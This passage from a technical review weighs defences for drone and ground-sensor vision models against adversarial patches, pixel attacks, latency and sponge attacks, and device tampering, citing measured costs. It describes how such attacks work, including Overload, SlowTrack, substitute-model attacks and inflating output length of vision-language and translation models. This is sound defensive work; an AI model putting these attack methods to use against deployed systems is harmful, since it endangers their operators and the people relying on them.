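*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with standard models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the images and the attack. The best-controlled comparison covers 30 models for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, each matched to a standard model of exactly the same design. These 30 models lost 8.5 points on average and were right 47% of the time under attack. Bunzel used older training recipes for some of the standard models, so the true loss may be larger.

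Adversarial training changes the values of a model's weights but not how many there are, so the finished model performs the same multiplications and runs as fast as before. It needs more computation only if the engineer picks a larger network to recover the lost accuracy. The top-ranked models are very large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists WideResNet-94-16 in first place on CIFAR-10. A slightly shallower version in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments has 316 million weights, while YOLOv5n, a detector for small boards, has 1.8 million.

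Even a modestly larger model takes noticeably more time and energy to run. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin in its 30 W mode. Replacing YOLOv5n with YOLOv8n, which has 2.7 million weights, raised the time per frame from 3.0 to 4.0 milliseconds and the energy from 36 to 47 millijoules, about a third more in each case.

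Better-planned training can avoid some of this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best robustness with a model that needed 20% less computation to train and 70% less per inference. That reduction would be useful on a drone, although nobody has shown that the result carries over from small photographs to object detection.

### Training on patches

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that training against faint changes to every pixel does little to protect a model from patches. For a scouting drone, it makes more sense to paste patches into the training images. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) did this with a YOLOv10 detector, giving each person in the images a 25% chance of carrying a patch. The detector's average precision on clean images fell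 only from 0.59 to 0.58. *IPG* (2025) used equal numbers of clean and attacked images to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images, but still found a slight drop.

Bayer and colleagues then optimised new patches against the hardened detector, retrained the detector on those patches, and repeated the cycle several times. Plain grey squares of the same size reduced average precision to 0.52. In the simplest version of the experiment, the optimised patches reduced it by another 0.10 on average. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data helped, but new patches made against a hardened detector still worked to some extent. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

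Optimising one patch took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end gaming GPU. An enemy with a captured drone could therefore build a patch against a new model in an afternoon, while the defender has to retrain the model and update every vehicle. Hardening is more useful against an enemy who has only a public detector to practise on. Bayer and colleagues' hardened detectors all did better than the standard detector against patches built to fool it.

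The protection can also be narrow. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests on a small classifier, patch training cut the success rate of one type of patch from 88% to 40%, but the rate rose to 62% when the attacker built the patch on a copy of the model that used fewer bits.

### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Engineers usually train models with 32-bit numbers. To quantize a model to 8 bits, software divides each number by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.537 becomes 54, which stands for 0.54. The model then needs a quarter of the memory, and many chips for small devices can run only 8-bit models. Engineers can round a finished model (post-training quantization) or imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training).

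Researchers disagree about whether lowering a model's numerical precision makes it easier to fool. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that it does. Rounding errors normally cancel out from layer to layer, but an adversarial change can combine with them and grow. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites earlier work that found the same amplification. It also cites a finding that robustness does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits, and a suggestion that precision stops mattering once an attack is strong enough.

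Costa and Pinto, however, found in 2024 that 8-bit models on small devices resisted several attacks much better than 32-bit ones. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) compared those results with those of their own attack. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 the model lost under each attack, with Huckelberry and colleagues' attack in the last row.

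| Attack | What the attacker observes | Loss at 32 bits | Loss at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 64 | 0 |
| Square, small changes | Confidence scores | 82 | 5 |
| Boundary | Labels only | 81 | 81 |
| GeoDA | Labels only | 77 | 75 |
| PGD on a substitute model | Labels only | 45 | 47 |

The 8-bit model looks almost immune to attacks that rely on small changes in the confidence scores, but it does no better than the 32-bit model against other attacks. To see why, suppose the toy detector rounds its score to the nearest 0.1. An attacker who changes one pixel by 0.02 moves the true score by 0.002, so the rounded score stays at 0.5 and the attacker can't tell whether to brighten or darken that pixel. But changing all 400 pixels by the same amount, each in the right direction, still lowers the score by 0.8. Rounding hides which way to change each pixel but does little to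 reduce the effect of the attack, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Huckelberry and colleagues got the direction from a substitute, an ordinary 32-bit network they trained on the 8-bit model's labels for 50,000 images. They estimated that collecting the labels would take half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. The attacker has to replace the camera's images with their own, which an enemy could do with a captured ground sensor.

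They describe the weakness as specific to quantized hardware. Their figures suggest a simpler reading, that the 8-bit and 32-bit models are about equally easy to fool and rounding stops only attackers who depend on the scores. Rounding may also make the model slightly harder to fool. The Boundary attack needed changes of 0.08 per pixel against the 8-bit model and 0.01 against the 32-bit one, although this could just mean that the attack searched less efficiently against the 8-bit model.

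### Lower precision and patches

Guesmi and colleagues tested models below 8 bits. Against faint pixel changes, 2-bit and 4-bit models stayed more accurate than the 32-bit version, but their accuracy fell faster as the attacks got stronger. Patches were much harder to stop. On ImageNet, patches built on a 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled that model 99% of the time, a 5-bit version 66% and a 2-bit version 56%.

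They conclude that quantization is not a defence against patches. That is fair, though a fall of 43 points is not negligible. An attacker who knew the bit width could probably recover some of that loss by building the patch on a quantized copy of the model. The benefit is also unavailable on many boards. Park and colleagues note, for example, that the AGX Orin's GPU cannot run models below 8 bits. At 8 bits, patch success on small photographs fell by 2 to 54 points, depending on the model and the type of patch.

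Quantizing an adversarially trained model can undo some of the benefit of that training. When Guesmi and colleagues rounded such a model after training, its accuracy under PGD attack fell from 75% to 63%. Its clean accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 78% to 65%, so the rounding seems to have reduced the model's accuracy in general, not just under attack. The original 75% looks too high, since it matches the best results from networks with hundreds of millions of weights, which suggests that the attack was weak.

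An assessor can check for gradient masking by attacking a 32-bit copy of the model and trying the resulting images on the quantized model. If those images fool the quantized model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack was failing because of masked gradients rather than because the model is robust. The attack software also needs to run at full precision, since *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were substantially stronger than the same attacks computed with 16-bit numbers.

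### Removing weights

Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little, and its effect on attacks depends on which ones it removes. If pruning removes the toy detector's 300 weak weights, the truck becomes harder to hide, as it did after adversarial training. If it removes 200 weights that carry half of the evidence, the clean score falls to 0.25 and the attack's effect falls to 0.4, so the attacker needs the same change per pixel as before to hide the truck.

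Park and colleagues removed 60% of YOLOv5n's weights without losing accuracy, but did not test the pruned model against attacks. An engineer who prunes a hardened model should repeat the attack tests afterwards. At 16 bits, the pruned YOLOv5n took only 7% less time and used only 11% less energy per frame, because a GPU's speed depends on more than the number of multiplications. Combining pruning with training against inputs that slow the model down is a separate matter.

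### Measured savings from quantization

*Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* (Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on a Jetson Nano, and its results look especially promising for small boards. Reducing YOLOv5s from 32 to 8 bits cut the time per frame from 142 to 45 milliseconds and the energy from 1,306 to 365 millijoules. Accuracy fell from 46.2% to 43.0%, or to 45.3% with quantization-aware training.

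These speeds are hard to explain, because the Nano's GPU can't do 8-bit inference in hardware. NVIDIA's support tables list no 8-bit mode for the Jetson TX1, which uses the same chip as the Nano, according to a reply on the company's developer forum. According to another forum thread, *Is INT8 PTQ even possible on Jetson Nano?*, 8-bit support starts with the later Xavier boards. The software may have used 16-bit numbers instead, and the paper does mix up its precision labels in places. It would be unwise to base a power budget on these figures.

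Newer boards support 8-bit inference, but the gain over 16 bits varies widely. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) measured a fruit detector in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) covers a controller for a two-armed robot, and *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026) covers a number-plate reader. The YOLOv5n figures come from Park and colleagues. The plate reader's energy per frame is its power multiplied by its time per frame.

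| Model | Board | Time, 16 to 8 bits | Energy per frame, 16 to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit detector | Orin Nano Super | 13.4 to 13.4 ms | 165 to 143 mJ |
| Robot controller | Orin Nano Super | 17.9 to 12.7 ms | Not given |
| Number-plate reader | Orin Nano | 11.2 to 6.8 ms | 132 to 64 mJ |
| YOLOv5n | AGX Orin | 3.0 to 2.7 ms | 36 to 31 mJ |
| Pruned YOLOv5n, rounding steps written into the model file | AGX Orin | 2.8 to 3.9 ms | 32 to 43 mJ |

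In the last row, the model ran slower at 8 bits because writing every rounding step into the file forced NVIDIA's software to add extra conversion layers. The fruit detector also lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy at 8 bits and gained no speed.

The step from 32 to 16 bits is a safer choice. It cut the fruit detector's time from 19.5 to 13.4 milliseconds and its energy from 287 to 165 millijoules, with almost no change in accuracy. The time saved can make it possible to run a monitor such as feature squeezing with one squeezed copy, which takes two inferences per frame. At 30 frames a second, the limit is 33 milliseconds per frame, and two inferences take 39 milliseconds at 32 bits but only 27 at 16 bits.

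### Several models, or a random one

An engineer can run three different models and accept the majority answer, so that an attack has to fool at least two of them. The total running time is the sum of the three models' times. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) measured three bird classifiers on an Orin Nano at 3.2, 2.2 and 10.3 milliseconds, which add up to 15.7 milliseconds, about five times as long as the first one alone. The paper combined the models to improve accuracy and did not test the ensemble against attacks.

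Voting among models gives limited protection because a patch that fools one model often fools others. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests, patches built on one small network fooled two other designs 84% and 79% of the time, so most of them would probably have defeated a three-way vote. An attacker with copies of all three models can also optimise a patch against all of them together.

Pairing a robust classifier with a standard one may be a better use of a second model. Bunzel found that MixedNUTS, which does this, came closest to the best standard model on CIFAR-10, trailing it by 4.3 points. The standard classifier recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but the vehicle has to run both models.

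Randomised inference stores several versions of a model, for example with different numbers of bits, and picks one at random for each frame. It needs storage for all the versions but runs only one inference per frame. Suppose a patch on a truck fools two of three versions. A drone that always uses one of those two never detects the truck, while one that picks at random detects it in about a third of frames, which gives the tracker detections to use. The chance of ten misses in a row is under 2%.

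This defence fails if the patch fools every version of the model. Guesmi and colleagues say that one such method, Double-Win Quantization, works well against faint pixel changes but poorly against patches. Their own method instead varies the number of bits during training and adds patches built at different precisions. They report that it reduces patch success by up to 25% compared with earlier defences and lowers clean accuracy by under 2%.

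### A defence that appeared to save energy

Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested a defence on the BrainChip Akida AKD1000. This chip runs spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses (spikes) only when there is a signal to pass on, so fewer spikes use less energy. The network checked data from a simulated lunar rover for faults, and an attack succeeded if the network classified a fault as normal.

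The defence has three layers. The first encodes each reading as a set of probabilities over several spike patterns, so small shifts in timing matter less. The second uses adaptive thresholds to make a unit harder to trigger just after it has fired. The chip keeps learning during operation, and the third layer slows that learning in connections whose weights have been changing erratically. Kaczmarek added the layers one at a time.

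| Configuration | PGD success | Timing attack success | Energy per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ |
| Input encoding | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ |
| Plus adaptive thresholds | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ |
| Plus limits on learning | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ |

Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. Kaczmarek attributes the energy saving to fewer spikes and expects no saving on a GPU, which would do the same multiplications anyway.

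The energy figures leave out the input encoding, which is part of the defence. They come from sensors on the Akida board, but the encoding runs on the host, a workstation with an Intel Core i7 processor. The 51.4 microjoules therefore cover processing the extra spikes that the encoding sends to the chip, but not computing them. The encoding added about 0.08 milliseconds outside the chip. If the host drew 20 watts for that long, it would use 1,600 microjoules, about 35 times as much as the chip. A small embedded processor would use less, but probably enough to cancel a saving of 3.1 microjoules. Oddly, the extra delay does not appear in the timings for the two fuller configurations, which use the same encoding.

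The defense also needs to be tested against stronger attacks. Kaczmarek gave the attacker full access to the model but used standard PGD, with ten steps and the usual approximate gradients for spiking networks. The paper describes no attempt to adapt the attack to the encoding, the moving thresholds or the limits on learning. Any of these could hide gradients as 8-bit rounding does, so the fall to 18.7% may overstate the protection. Both attacks altered the data digitally, so the results are little evidence of protection against physical attacks, such as a painted truck.

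### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Training cost | Running cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on faint changes | About 9 times normal | None at the same model size | Up to about 75% accuracy under attack on small photographs; little against patches |
| Adversarial training on patches | Hours per patch, plus retraining | None at the same model size | Helps against known patches; new ones still work |
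| 8-bit quantization | None, or a short retraining | Usually a saving | Stops attackers who rely on confidence scores |
| Pruning | Repeated retraining | Saved 7% of time, 11% of energy | Not measured |
| Three-model vote | Three models to train | About 5 times in the example | Limited by transfer between models |
| Random precision | Training at several precisions | One inference, more storage | Good against faint changes, weak against patches |
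| Akida defence | Not reported | 6% less on the chip; host not counted | PGD success cut from 82% to 19%, without an adapted attack |

For the scouting drone, patch training at 16 bits is the best choice because it adds no overhead in flight and leaves time to run a monitor. The training data should include the stripes, nets and paint that the enemy already uses. The ground sensor's model has to run at 8 bits or fewer to fit in memory. Quantization-aware training is worthwhile there for accuracy, but the threat table should not rate the sensor as any harder to fool.

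## Stopping inputs that waste time and energy

A latency attack makes a model do far more computation than usual on an input of ordinary size, so that the vehicle running the model misses its deadlines or drains its battery. A detector that finds every truck is useless if its results arrive too late. Some latency attacks leave the labels correct, so a monitor that checks only the labels may miss the attack.

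*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), traces most of these attacks to the same weakness. The running time of some part of the software depends on how many items, such as boxes, tracks or words, one stage passes to the next, and the attacker inflates that number.

### Why object detectors are exposed

The neural network in a YOLO detector does the same calculations for every frame, but the amount of work in the step after it varies. For a 640-by-640 image, YOLOv5 proposes up to 25,200 candidate boxes. The software discards those with low confidence, which usually leaves a few dozen, often with several around the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the most confident box remaining.

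NMS measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes offset horizontally by 2 pixels share 80 square pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. This exceeds a typical threshold of 0.45, so NMS deletes the box with the lower confidence score.

In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of candidate boxes, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ candidates. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates, about 50 million for 10,000, and about 318 million if all 25,200 boxes pass the confidence filter.

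*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack that changes an image's pixels to raise the confidence of as many boxes as possible. The attack divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells that have few boxes so far. In tests with YOLOv5s on a Jetson NX, using 1,000 everyday photographs, the median time per image rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, and most attacked images produced more than 20,000 candidates for NMS. When images arrived in a continuous stream, the average time rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, which cut the frame rate from 43.5 to 4.3 a second. Attacking only a quarter of the images cut it to 12.3. Desktop and server GPUs slowed by a factor of three to six.

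The attack needs a copy of the model and direct access to the pixels, so an attacker could not carry it out just by painting a truck. Monteuuis and colleagues tested *Overload* and three similar attacks on 15 YOLO models, in a study described in Gu and colleagues' survey. Attacks built for one version or size of YOLO did not work on others. The study also concluded that an attacker could not push NMS past a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if it ran on a GPU. Even 100 milliseconds is too long for a drone with 33 milliseconds per frame. Chen and colleagues' 230 milliseconds would be acceptable under a 500-millisecond limit, but it is about seven times the drone's limit.

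Newer models are less exposed. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 candidates to NMS, which limits it to about 32 million comparisons, a tenth of YOLOv5's maximum. The survey lists two physical attacks that use projectors, with reported delays of 2.5 seconds and up to 8.1 seconds. Daylight makes a projected image harder to see, so a scouting drone is probably safer from these attacks than a robot working indoors or at night.

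### Training a detector to produce fewer phantom boxes

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), defend the detector by retraining it. They first work out how many candidates the computer can process in time. NMS has to meet this condition:

$$\alpha\frac{n^2}{S} + \beta\frac{n}{B} < T - T_{\text{net}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates, $S$ is the speed at which the GPU calculates overlaps, and $B$ is the memory bandwidth between the GPU and the main processor. $T$ is the time available per frame and $T_{\text{net}}$ is the time the neural network takes. An engineer finds the scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing the board. Solving for $n$ gives the largest number of candidates the board can handle:

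$$n < \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha}{S}\left(T - T_{\text{net}}\right)} - \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues print this solution with a minus sign under the root and without the final term. That must be a mistake, because it would mean that a board with more spare time could handle fewer boxes.

Suppose a board needs 50 milliseconds to run non-maximum suppression (NMS) on 10,000 candidates, 40 for the comparisons and 10 for moving data. If the network takes 13 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame, 20 remain for NMS, which is enough for about 5,900 candidates. Doubling the remaining time to 40 milliseconds raises the limit only to about 8,800, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Comparisons are the bottleneck on Jetson boards, while on desktop GPUs the bottleneck is mostly data transfer.

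The retraining is a form of adversarial training, with two changes. First, the simulated attack targets the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a region contains any object. Wang and colleagues found that raising this score has nearly the same effect on the detector as *Overload* does. Second, the simulated attack alters only the background, where phantom boxes are easier to create. This reduces the harm that training does to the detection of real objects.

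Training starts with masks that protect each object completely from the simulated attack. If the trained detector still produces more candidates under attack than the board can handle, the program shrinks the masks and retrains from the original model. It repeats this until the number of candidates is below the limit.

On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. Across three generations of YOLO, the retrained detectors took 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds per frame, all fast enough for 30 frames per second. A 2024 version of *Can't Slow me Down* also reports that converting a model to NVIDIA's faster TensorRT format does not remove the weakness, but the defence still works after conversion.

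The cost is accuracy on every clean frame. The table shows average precision, in percent, for two of the detectors.

| Detector and images | Clean, standard | Clean, retrained | *Overload*, standard | *Overload*, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, everyday photographs (VOC) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s, driving scenes (BDD) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, everyday photographs (VOC) | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
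| YOLOv8s, driving scenes (BDD) | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

Wang and colleagues highlight the 4.4-point loss in the first row. The driving scenes are a better guide for a drone because they contain small vehicles and a lot of background. On those scenes, YOLOv5s lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its precision, which is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that the drone may never face.

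Random resizing takes less effort and needs no retraining. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) squashed or stretched the height of each image by a random factor, which disrupts a carefully tuned attack pattern. Their best result came from shrinking the height by 20 to 35% with YOLOv5-large. This cut NMS time by 90%, from 11.2 to 1.1 milliseconds, and total time from 28.4 to 17.8 milliseconds, the same as without an attack. The detector also found 76% of the original objects, up from 42%. These timings come from desktop GPUs, and they do not report how many objects the detector misses in clean images that have been resized. A distant truck only 10 pixels high would shrink to about 7 or 8, so an engineer should measure how many objects are missed before using this defense.

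### When the overload moves to the tracker

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, learn to give one box per object, so they do not need NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked all three on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the phantom boxes slowed the tracker, which compares each new box with each existing track.

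With changes of up to 8 steps per pixel on the 255-step scale, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, and no frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline. Replacing an older detector with one of the detectors tested therefore removes much of the danger, at least against faint digital changes. With changes of up to 32 steps, the worst combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

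Attackers can also exploit the way a tracker keeps a lost object for a while in case it reappears, which lets phantoms build up from frame to frame. Suppose a detector can report at most five boxes per frame, and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for four frames. Following two pedestrians normally takes 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons between tracks and boxes. An attacker who supplies five phantoms in every frame can build up 20 tracks, which need 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons, without exceeding the limit.

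The SlowTrack attack works this way. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a Jetson AGX Orin at full power, where it increased the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The paper's defence uses clean video to set limits on how many tracks and boxes enter each round of matching. If the number of tracks or the share of successful matches looks abnormal, it also restricts new tracks. After three suspicious frames out of five, it starts deleting tracks that are very new or poorly matched.

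With the defence on, tracking took 6.3 milliseconds under attack, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The defence adds about 1 millisecond per frame and lowers tracking accuracy on clean video by about one percentage point.

Gu and colleagues state that the defence keeps the tracker responsive but does not restore its accuracy. While the deletion rule is active, it removes every new track, including those of real vehicles that have just come into view. The average number of tracks under attack fell to 1.8, in a scene that normally has about 20. They tested the defence only with attack images made for an undefended system.

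### Models that save effort on easy inputs

In an early-exit model, a small classifier makes a prediction after each group of layers, and if its confidence is high enough, the model skips the remaining layers. Suppose the exits come after 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds, and 80%, 10% and 10% of frames use them. The average is then 7 milliseconds. An attacker who sufficiently lowers the early classifiers' confidence can force every frame to take 20 milliseconds, nearly three times the average.

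Gu and colleagues' survey reports that the DeepSloth attack removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits. In one test, a small device ran the first part of a model and sent difficult images to a server for the rest. The attack caused at least 96% of images to be sent to the server and raised the average time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images, and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. A drone that relied on a server in this way would get no result for most of its frames under attack if jamming cut its link.

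DefQ, a defence that rounds off fine detail in the camera's JPEG compression, restored early exits for at least 85% of images. It may fail against an adaptive attack. In a similar system that sent uncertain images to a server, such attacks defeated all 12 simple image filters tested, including JPEG compression and random resizing.

The safest remedy is to ensure that even the slowest path meets the deadline. In the example, the slowest path takes 20 milliseconds, which fits within a 33-millisecond frame, so the attack can waste energy but cannot cause a missed deadline. If the slowest path does not fit, the model is too large for the board, and early exits have only hidden the problem. For a battery-powered ground sensor, the wasted energy is more serious because it shortens the mission even if every answer arrives on time.

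Some chips also save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and sponge attacks try to reduce that saving. Altered inputs seem to have little effect on image classifiers, and one study cited in the survey found that they raised energy use by at most about 3%. Sponge poisoning can have a larger effect because the attacker interferes with training, so the finished model wastes energy on every input. It raised energy use by up to 57% in a simulated chip.

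Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, poisoned models that recognise human activity from motion sensors. They replaced the normal training loss $L$ with

$$L_{\text{sponge}} = L - \lambda E$$

where $E$ is roughly the number of non-zero activations and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Subtracting $E$ rewards the model for keeping more units active. As a defence, they pruned the finished model, which needs no control over the training. Removing 10% of the neurons noticeably reduced energy and delay with similar accuracy, while heavier pruning made the model less accurate.

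These measurements are weak evidence of what would happen on a real sensor. Hasan and colleagues ran the models on a desktop PC with a powerful graphics card, and some energy readings were so small that the software recorded them as zero. Ordinary GPU software does not usually skip calculations involving zeros, so it is unclear why the poisoned models used more energy there. Pruning also reduced the energy use of the clean models, so part of the saving was unrelated to the attack. The survey credits this work with reducing the energy overhead from about 4 times to 1.3 times, but those numbers do not appear in the paper's text. Pruning is still a reasonable precaution for a model from an outside supplier if the engineer measures the model's energy use on the actual chip before and after pruning.

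An attacker can also cause slowdowns by flipping bits in a model's stored weights, which calls for protection of the device itself.

### Language and vision-language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker can slow it down by making the answer longer. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it by altering the image. The survey by Gu and colleagues covers research in which altered images made such models write about eight times as much as usual and take 2 to 24 times as long, depending on the model. Attackers without access to the model's internals at best slightly more than doubled the length and the time.

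Most of these tests used large computers, but one attack on translation models was tested on a mobile device. Changing a single character or token could keep the model writing until it reached its length limit, and the altered sentences used more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones. High length limits were part of the problem. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs.

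Small boards have little time to spare for needlessly long outputs. If a drone's model writes 10 tokens a second, a normal 40-token decision takes 4 seconds, not counting the time needed to read the input. With a limit of 500 tokens, an attacker could stretch that to 50 seconds. A limit of 60 tokens reduces the worst case to 6 seconds, but it also cuts off longer legitimate answers, perhaps before they reach the decision. Asking for the decision first and the explanation afterwards avoids most of that problem. The software has to enforce the limit, because the model may ignore an instruction to be brief.

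### Limits on work and time

An engineer can start by calculating how much slowdown the vehicle can tolerate. Suppose a frame normally takes time $T$, the deadline is $D$, and the vulnerable step takes up a share $f$ of the normal time. Gu and colleagues show that the vehicle misses its deadline only if the attack slows that step by more than

$$A = 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

Suppose a frame normally takes 20 milliseconds, the deadline is 33 milliseconds, and NMS takes 10% of the frame time. NMS could then grow from 2 to 15 milliseconds before the frame was late, so $A$ is 7.5. In a low-power mode where the frame already takes 30 milliseconds, $A$ is only 2.

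The first control is a limit on how many boxes enter NMS. A cap of 1,000 means at most 499,500 comparisons, however strong the attack. In the widely used Ultralytics software for YOLO, the `max_nms` setting controls this limit, but its default of 30,000 is higher than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can reach. It is easy to confuse with `max_det`, which limits the boxes that leave NMS after the comparisons are finished. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered `max_det` from 300 to 10 and got far fewer boxes under attack, but this did not reduce the work inside NMS. Nobody seems to have published timings under attack for lower values of `max_nms`, so an engineer would need to measure them.

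A cap discards real targets in crowded scenes. If each vehicle produces about 20 candidates, a cap of 1,000 covers about 50 vehicles. In a depot with 80, the software would drop the least confident candidates, which often belong to small, distant or half-hidden vehicles. In *TrackFlood*, capping the tracker's input at 10 boxes per frame brought RT-DETR's running time under attack almost back to normal, but kept only 42% of the boxes in clean video. With YOLO26, which reports fewer objects, a cap of five kept 67%.

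During an attack the losses can be worse, because the cap keeps the boxes with the highest confidence scores and *Overload* makes its phantoms score as high as possible. A phantom scored at 0.9 displaces a real truck scored at 0.6. A separate cap for each region of the image stops phantoms in the sky from displacing trucks on the road, but phantoms on the road can still displace them.

**A hard deadline** can cover causes of delay that the cap misses. When time runs out, the software abandons the frame or uses whatever boxes it has, then moves on to the next frame. An attacker who can slow every frame then blinds the vehicle instead of slowing it. Chen and colleagues point out that the limit has to change with the hardware. It also has to change with the power mode, because a limit that suits a Jetson at 50 W might reject every frame at 15 W.

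The timer must also be able to interrupt the slow step. Ultralytics has a time limit for NMS, but when it expires, the software only skips the remaining images in the batch. A drone that processes one frame at a time has no remaining images, so this limit would not help it.

**Timing each frame** takes almost no computation, and a run of slow frames can reveal an attack that leaves every label correct. But a hot processor or another program can also slow the model and cause false alarms, which is why Gu and colleagues designed *TrackShield* to monitor the number of tracks and matches. Recording both the time and the number of candidates helps narrow down the cause. If only the time rises, heat or another program is more likely. If both rise, the cause is either a crowded scene or an attack that floods the model with phantom objects. The two can't be distinguished from these measurements alone,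 so the alarm is best used to trigger a closer check of the image.

If the delays continue, the last control is to switch to a smaller, faster detector. It will miss more small and distant targets, and it has to be in memory already because the vehicle does not have time to load it.

A smaller backup model of the same design may not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues attacked YOLOv5n, the smallest in its family, it slowed from 50 to 7.4 frames a second. They built that attack for YOLOv5n, and Monteuuis and colleagues' results suggest that images made for the larger model would probably have failed. But Chen and colleagues also found that one image can carry an attack on several models at once, so an enemy who has captured the drone could prepare an attack that works on both. A detector without NMS is a better backup, with a cap on the number of boxes it passes to the tracker.

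## Protecting the model and software on the device

Every check described so far depends on the vehicle running the software and weights its engineers installed. An attacker who can edit files on the device can set a monitor's alarm threshold so high that the alarm never goes off, or swap the detector for one that ignores trucks. Preventing this is mostly ordinary computer security, starting when the device boots.

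### Secure boot and signed models

In secure boot, each program checks the next one before starting it. A small program built permanently into the chip checks a digital signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the operating system. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature for a file, but any device with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single byte of the file makes the signature invalid.

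An engineer can extend the chain to the model file. The signature should also cover the monitor's thresholds and settings such as the cap on candidate boxes, because changing any of them can disable a defence. It should include a version number so that an enemy can't reinstall an old, correctly signed model with a known weakness. Signing stops an enemy from replacing files on the device or altering an update in transit, but it doesn't protect against a model that someone corrupted before the developer signed it.

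A plain checksum is not enough to detect deliberate tampering. According to *ASSURED* (2018), an attacker who can change the code can also craft a file with the right checksum or overwrite the stored reference value. Modern microcontrollers therefore use cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that are very hard to forge, and keep the reference values in fuses that can be set only once.

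Secure boot slows start-up but does not slow inference. Studies cited in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) found that it lengthened start-up by 4 to 36% on Raspberry Pi and BeagleBone boards. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) measured a delay of just under 1.5 seconds on a microcontroller that did its cryptography in software. *PA-Boot* (2022), which makes a computer's processors authenticate each other, increased the number of start-up instructions by about 5%, which added an estimated 15 milliseconds on a small Arm processor. These delays hardly matter before launch, but if the computer restarts in flight, a drone travelling at 15 metres a second covers about another 22 metres during a 1.5-second delay.

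A flaw in one trusted program can defeat secure boot. In September 2026, Kaiser's *Security Advisory* reported a flaw in NVIDIA's software for the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor boards. Someone with physical access to a board could take control during start-up and obtain the key to its encrypted disk. Secure boot did not prevent this because the flaw was in NVIDIA's own trusted start-up script. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1, but the 38 series for Thor had no fix when Kaiser published. Kaiser also recommends locking the start-up menu and setting the owner's own key in the fuses instead of relying on the default.

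### Encrypted weights and key storage

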